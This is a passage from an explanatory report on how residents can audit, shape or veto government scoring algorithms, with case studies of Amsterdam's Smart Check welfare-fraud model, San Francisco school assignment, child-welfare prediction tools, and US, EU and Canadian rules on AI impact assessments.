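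A more basic problem is that different values can produce the same ranking. If every characteristic can affect both a household's gain and its welfare weight, analysts can explain the ranking entirely by welfare weights and assume that outcomes do not count. To rule this out, they need a characteristic that changes how much a household gains but gives officials no reason to favour that household. They can then compare households that officials should regard as equally deserving but that would gain different amounts.

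Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, and considered it unlikely that officials cared about such details for their own sake. This assumption is open to challenge because the poverty score used household structure as a sign of poverty. Analysts who reject it can still fix some of the values and estimate the rest. For instance, they can assume that everyone's welfare counts equally and estimate how much each outcome would then have to matter.

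The method also treats any outcome the researchers did not measure as unaffected or worthless. If PROGRESA helped some families invest in a farm, and officials valued that, the published weights would be wrong. Even perfect estimates would show only which values are consistent with the ranking. Officials may have been wrong about who would benefit, or may have compromised on a ranking that reflected nobody's values exactly.

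### Publishing the comparison as an audit

An agency could publish the implied weights beside the ones people say they want, as the transplant network did in 2020. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) call this a "value audit" in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* and suggest that officials could run one on a proposed rule before adopting it. A charity wouldn't need officials' permission to audit a plan for allocating vaccines, for example, and take the results to a public hearing.

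Working out the values an algorithm serves requires data. The researchers published their data and code for PROGRESA, but the lung lists are available only under restrictions. Estimating who gains most is also much easier after a randomised pilot, which many programmes never have. Analysts can estimate exchange rates like those for lungs without a pilot, but they cannot then tell whether some people rank higher because the algorithm favours them or because they would benefit more.

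Exchange rates are a better basis for an audit than percentages because they do not change with the range of the data, so people can understand them without knowing, for example, the longest wait. In the earlier housing survey, respondents treated one percentage point of risk of death as equal to six months of waiting. Suppose a city's actual rankings imply that one point equals two months. Relative to waiting time, the algorithm gives risk of death a third of the importance that respondents wanted. Auditors should ask residents about the same criteria, in the same units, that they use when estimating exchange rates from the rankings.

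Auditors should also choose the outcomes and main assumptions before seeing any results, and report what they find under other reasonable assumptions. Otherwise, an agency or a critic could select whatever makes the algorithm look fair or unfair. An audit of PROGRESA done this way would report both the positive and the negative estimates for indigenous households.

If a gap remains under most assumptions, the agency should have to explain it or change the rule. There may be a good explanation. For instance, lungs deteriorate on long journeys, so part of the old weight on distance protected patients. Participants who gave efficiency a weight of 10% may not have taken that into account. An audit of lung allocation should cover who received lungs as well as who ranked highest, since staff placed about 15% of lungs out of sequence in 2024.

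Analysts can also run the calculation in reverse to see the effects of a different set of values. A version of PROGRESA that aimed only to reduce school absences would have favoured better-off families. A version based on residents' answers in 2023 would have raised average consumption by about 1.4% and slightly reduced absences and sick days. These average outcomes are close to those of the actual programme, but the priority for indigenous households would have risen from 0.61 to 2.29 on the scale in the table, and different families would have received the money. An audit therefore needs to report who would gain or lose a place under each set of values, as well as the averages.

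## What if residents reject the algorithm?

Asking residents to weight the criteria in a score assumes there will be a score. A resident who thinks the agency should not score people at all can only adjust a system she does not want or decline to answer.

### The critique of fixed choices

Robertson and Salehi base this objection on San Francisco's school system, where parents ranked schools and an algorithm assigned places. They argue that such a system assumes that parents have settled preferences about the available schools, that those preferences cover everything parents need, and that adding them up shows what is best for everyone.

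In interviews, parents said they found it hard to form their preferences. They could rank any of 72 elementary schools. Many toured several, searched disorganised websites and asked other parents, so their lists depended partly on whom they knew. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly favoured a few schools they saw as the best, often those with more white, well-off pupils.

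The ranked list also left out what some families wanted most. A parent without a car could rank a good school across the city, but might have no way to get her child there if no school bus served it. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them, which parents could not request by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi call this form of voice "insufficient and unequal", because rankings convey little about anyone's needs, and least about those of families whom the existing schools serve badly.

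Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most eligible children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

Agencies can still ask residents for their preferences. Robertson and Salehi think that doing so can build trust where people have roughly equal power. They suggest that parents could also weight features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the priority rules, and discuss which features belong on the list. In 2014 a doctoral student's simulations helped persuade San Francisco officials not to put local children ahead of those from underserved neighbourhoods. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have similar simulations. But parents who had no time to research 72 schools may also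 have no time for public meetings, even with the childcare and transport that the researchers recommend.

A school district needs some rule for assigning places when more children want a school than it can take. If parents reject one algorithm, the district still needs another method. An agency that checks people for errors or fraud has more freedom, because it could carry out fewer checks or none.

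### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare benefits, a caseworker can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

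The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It gave each application a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

In late 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. Council members considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. They also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency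 or democratic control. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, the same rate as in the earlier example in which four out of five flags were wrong.

Developers could answer only the first objection by changing the model. They removed age and other contested variables, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. The council had rejected the project, but the city treated its answer as advice on design. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That was understandable so soon after the childcare benefits scandal.

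### Which people should bear the mistakes?

Staff then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out several ways to compare the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
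| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is a value judgement, much like choosing a weight. Another city could reasonably have chosen the third measure, which considers only people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation.

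The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, staff retrained it, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap nearly disappeared, but the one between full-time parents and other people grew.

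Staff also checked the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. By spring 2023, the city thought Smart Check was better. The city stated in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot was supposed to test those claims.

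### Two accounts of the pilot

During the pilot in mid-2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city and the journalists describe the results differently:

| | City's summary | Journalists' investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Appeared better than the old method | 20% better than caseworkers in earlier internal tests, but no better in the pilot |
| Flags | Fewer false alarms | More people flagged, with almost the same share of flags correct |
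| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones |

The two accounts of false alarms are hard to reconcile. If caseworkers flag 100 people and half of those flags are wrong, they raise 50 false alarms. A model that flags 130 people with the same error rate raises 65. More flags at the same error rate must mean more false alarms, unless the city was using a different comparison.

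The journalists' account has better support than the city's because Lighthouse Reports published its code and the aggregate results that city staff calculated for it, whereas the city's summary gives no performance figures. But the comparison with caseworkers is less reliable than it appears. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, nobody could compare the two on the same applications, and some of the difference in results could come from changes in who applied. The article from Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

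The cut-off may explain much of the disappointing performance. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse concludes that the cut-off was too low for real applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. The new bias would have been harder to correct because it ran opposite to the bias staff had just removed.

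The journalists could be right that there was a 22% gap, and the city could still be right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a gap of that size would stand out clearly from chance only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 320 people, a fifth of all applicants.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. De Koning and others had wanted about one more year to improve the model.

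Few systems could pass the test that Groot Wassink applied. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to completely prevent algorithms from discriminating, partly because people can establish discrimination only after it has happened. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who would not have passed either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this difficult because the old process had its own biases.

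Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, recipients' constant paperwork, and officials' distrust of them. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. One city council member wondered whether that money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

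In its summary, the city gives citizen participation a "crucial role" in the project's development. Participation did change the model, but there is little evidence that it ended the project. The city ran a live pilot after the Participation Council had advised against one. It stopped the project 20 months after that advice, when its own tests failed to rule out discrimination. But the council had raised discrimination first, and its opposition may have made an uncertain result harder for politicians to defend. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

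### What families wanted instead of child-welfare scores

Amsterdam's officials asked about a plan they had already begun to develop. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead asked people whether child-welfare agencies should use predictive tools at all. Many US agencies use scores from these tools to help decide which families to investigate. The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated or people who worked in the system, and some were both.

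Of 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current scores would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one said they trusted agencies to make unbiased decisions, while 26 did not. Parents and caseworkers shared many criticisms. They feared that scores would put more poor, Black and Latino families under surveillance without giving them more help.

Many of their proposals would have used the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families, instead of families. One participant argued that six earlier cases against a family showed that the agency had failed to help six times. Two suggested a tool that would show teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a family needed a support service instead of a report. Others would use scores to offer childcare or money, though some feared that an offer of help from an agency would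 lead to an investigation.

Participants also proposed changes that need no algorithm, such as smaller caseloads, better training and direct payments to families. If agencies kept the scores, participants wanted strict limits on their use, regular checks for racial bias, no demographic data or postcodes in the scoring, and more control for affected families.

The participants objected to different things. In one workshop, all four participants were child-welfare workers, and all favoured abolishing the system, while several parents who were very critical of it wanted to shrink and reform it. One parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the scores, and two workers wanted the opposite. An agency that asked only "do you support this tool?" would have learned very little about what they wanted.

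Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these scores at all, but a sample like theirs cannot establish that. They found participants through their contacts in the field and an organisation for affected parents, so people with strong complaints were probably overrepresented. They recruited few people who had been in foster care and no children, so they heard little from the people harmed by missed cases. The study is better evidence of what alternatives people suggest when given the chance than of how many people hold each view.

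An earlier team had worked with an agency and asked families and staff about particular design choices. It also found distrust, and recommended more transparency and better communication. Stapleton and colleagues' participants instead wanted rules, evaluations and control over decisions. The two studies had different participants, but they also asked different questions, and people asked how to display a score are unlikely to propose giving the budget to families.

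### From consultation to a veto

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of public participation on a ladder by how much power officials give up. On the lower rungs, officials inform people or collect their opinions. Higher up, residents negotiate what a project should do, and at the top they control it. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes how researchers now apply the ladder to AI.

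*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that most projects that invite people to help design AI consult them on matters the designers have already defined, but don't let them make the main design decisions. Critics call the worst cases "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a public database of failed attempts, so that designers can learn from them.

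A ladder has only one dimension, and people can have a great deal of influence in one respect and hardly any in another. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, propose ten separate axes for evaluating how people without technical training take part. Even two, the breadth of the question and the force of the answer, separate several cases that might otherwise look alike:

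| Case | What people could decide or comment on | Force of their answer |
|---|---|---|
| US lung exercise, 2020 | Weights for six criteria | Advice to a committee, whose own advice the board later overrode |
| Winterthur culture fund, 2025 | Which projects to pay for | Binding |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Whether to use the algorithm | Advice |
| Child-welfare workshops | Whether to use scores, and what to do instead | None, as no agency took part |

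The last two rows show a tradeoff between independence and influence, which Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge. Because they worked independently, they could ask whether the scores should exist, but no agency had any reason to listen. Researchers who work with an agency have more influence, but the agency has often already decided to use an algorithm or is required by law to use one.

Residents can also stop a project they were not consulted on. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. Campaigning like this takes time and contacts, which people applying for emergency housing may lack.

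The case for giving affected residents a formal veto is that they suffer most from the algorithm's mistakes, and that an agency that can ignore a refusal has little reason to ask a question when it may not like the answer. Amsterdam's council could see some of the dangers two years before the pilot's results were available.

But a small council may not represent everyone the decision affects, particularly people who would benefit from the algorithm. In child protection, a veto for investigated parents could put some children at risk, and a veto for former foster children might produce the opposite policy. Rejecting an algorithm also means making the decisions some other way. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home, and few recipients would have wanted to return to those visits. In housing, the alternative could be a queue, a lottery or a caseworker's judgement,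 each of which favours different people.

The city could have asked a fairer question by having the council choose between Smart Check, the existing caseworkers, random checks and fewer checks, with the expected number of needless investigations given for each. If members had still rejected the algorithm, the city would have known which alternative they preferred.

An agency that doesn't give residents a veto could still agree with them in advance on which results would end a pilot. In Amsterdam, they might have set a limit on how much more often the model could wrongly flag one group than another, and required enough cases to measure the difference. Residents who objected to any scoring would still have been overruled, but officials could not have decided afterwards what counted as failure.

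### What the law requires

In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), M-25-21, requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test a system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. Agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by the system's decisions, as Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* explains. OODA Loop's *White House orders federal agencies to accelerate AI adoption* lists public feedback channels among the safeguards.

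A feedback channel lets residents object, but the agency does not have to agree. The memo requires agencies to stop using a system if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but the agency makes that judgement, and public opposition alone does not require it to stop. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices if they publish the waiver and their reasons. The memo binds only federal agencies, so it would not govern a county's own housing score.

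Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to judge eligibility for essential benefits, may affect people's fundamental rights. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and what they will do if it happens. The article does not require them to consult the people affected, and the Act's preamble says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

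Even this duty does not apply yet. Amendments that the EU published in July 2026 moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use by then, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which was written while the amendments were still a proposal. The EU kept the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them, but agencies can now refer to their existing data protection assessments. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could narrow the assessments to data protection. Amsterdam's council would have had reason to worry about that, since two of its three objections went beyond the handling of personal data.

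Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments must also tell people about the system, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. These duties help people contest decisions in their own cases but do not give residents the power to refuse the system.

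None of the three obliges an agency to do what residents say. Amsterdam went further than they require by asking a council of recipients whether to proceed, but it was still free to ignore the council's answer.

Local law can require elected representatives to approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. Stapleton and colleagues suggest this approach for child-welfare scores, based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union that requires such approval for surveillance technology. Under such a law, Amsterdam's city council would have voted on Smart Check before the pilot. Instead, its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Benefit recipients would still have had no veto, since city councillors answer to all voters and most voters never apply for welfare. But the law could require councillors to publish the recipients' advice and respond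 to it before they vote.
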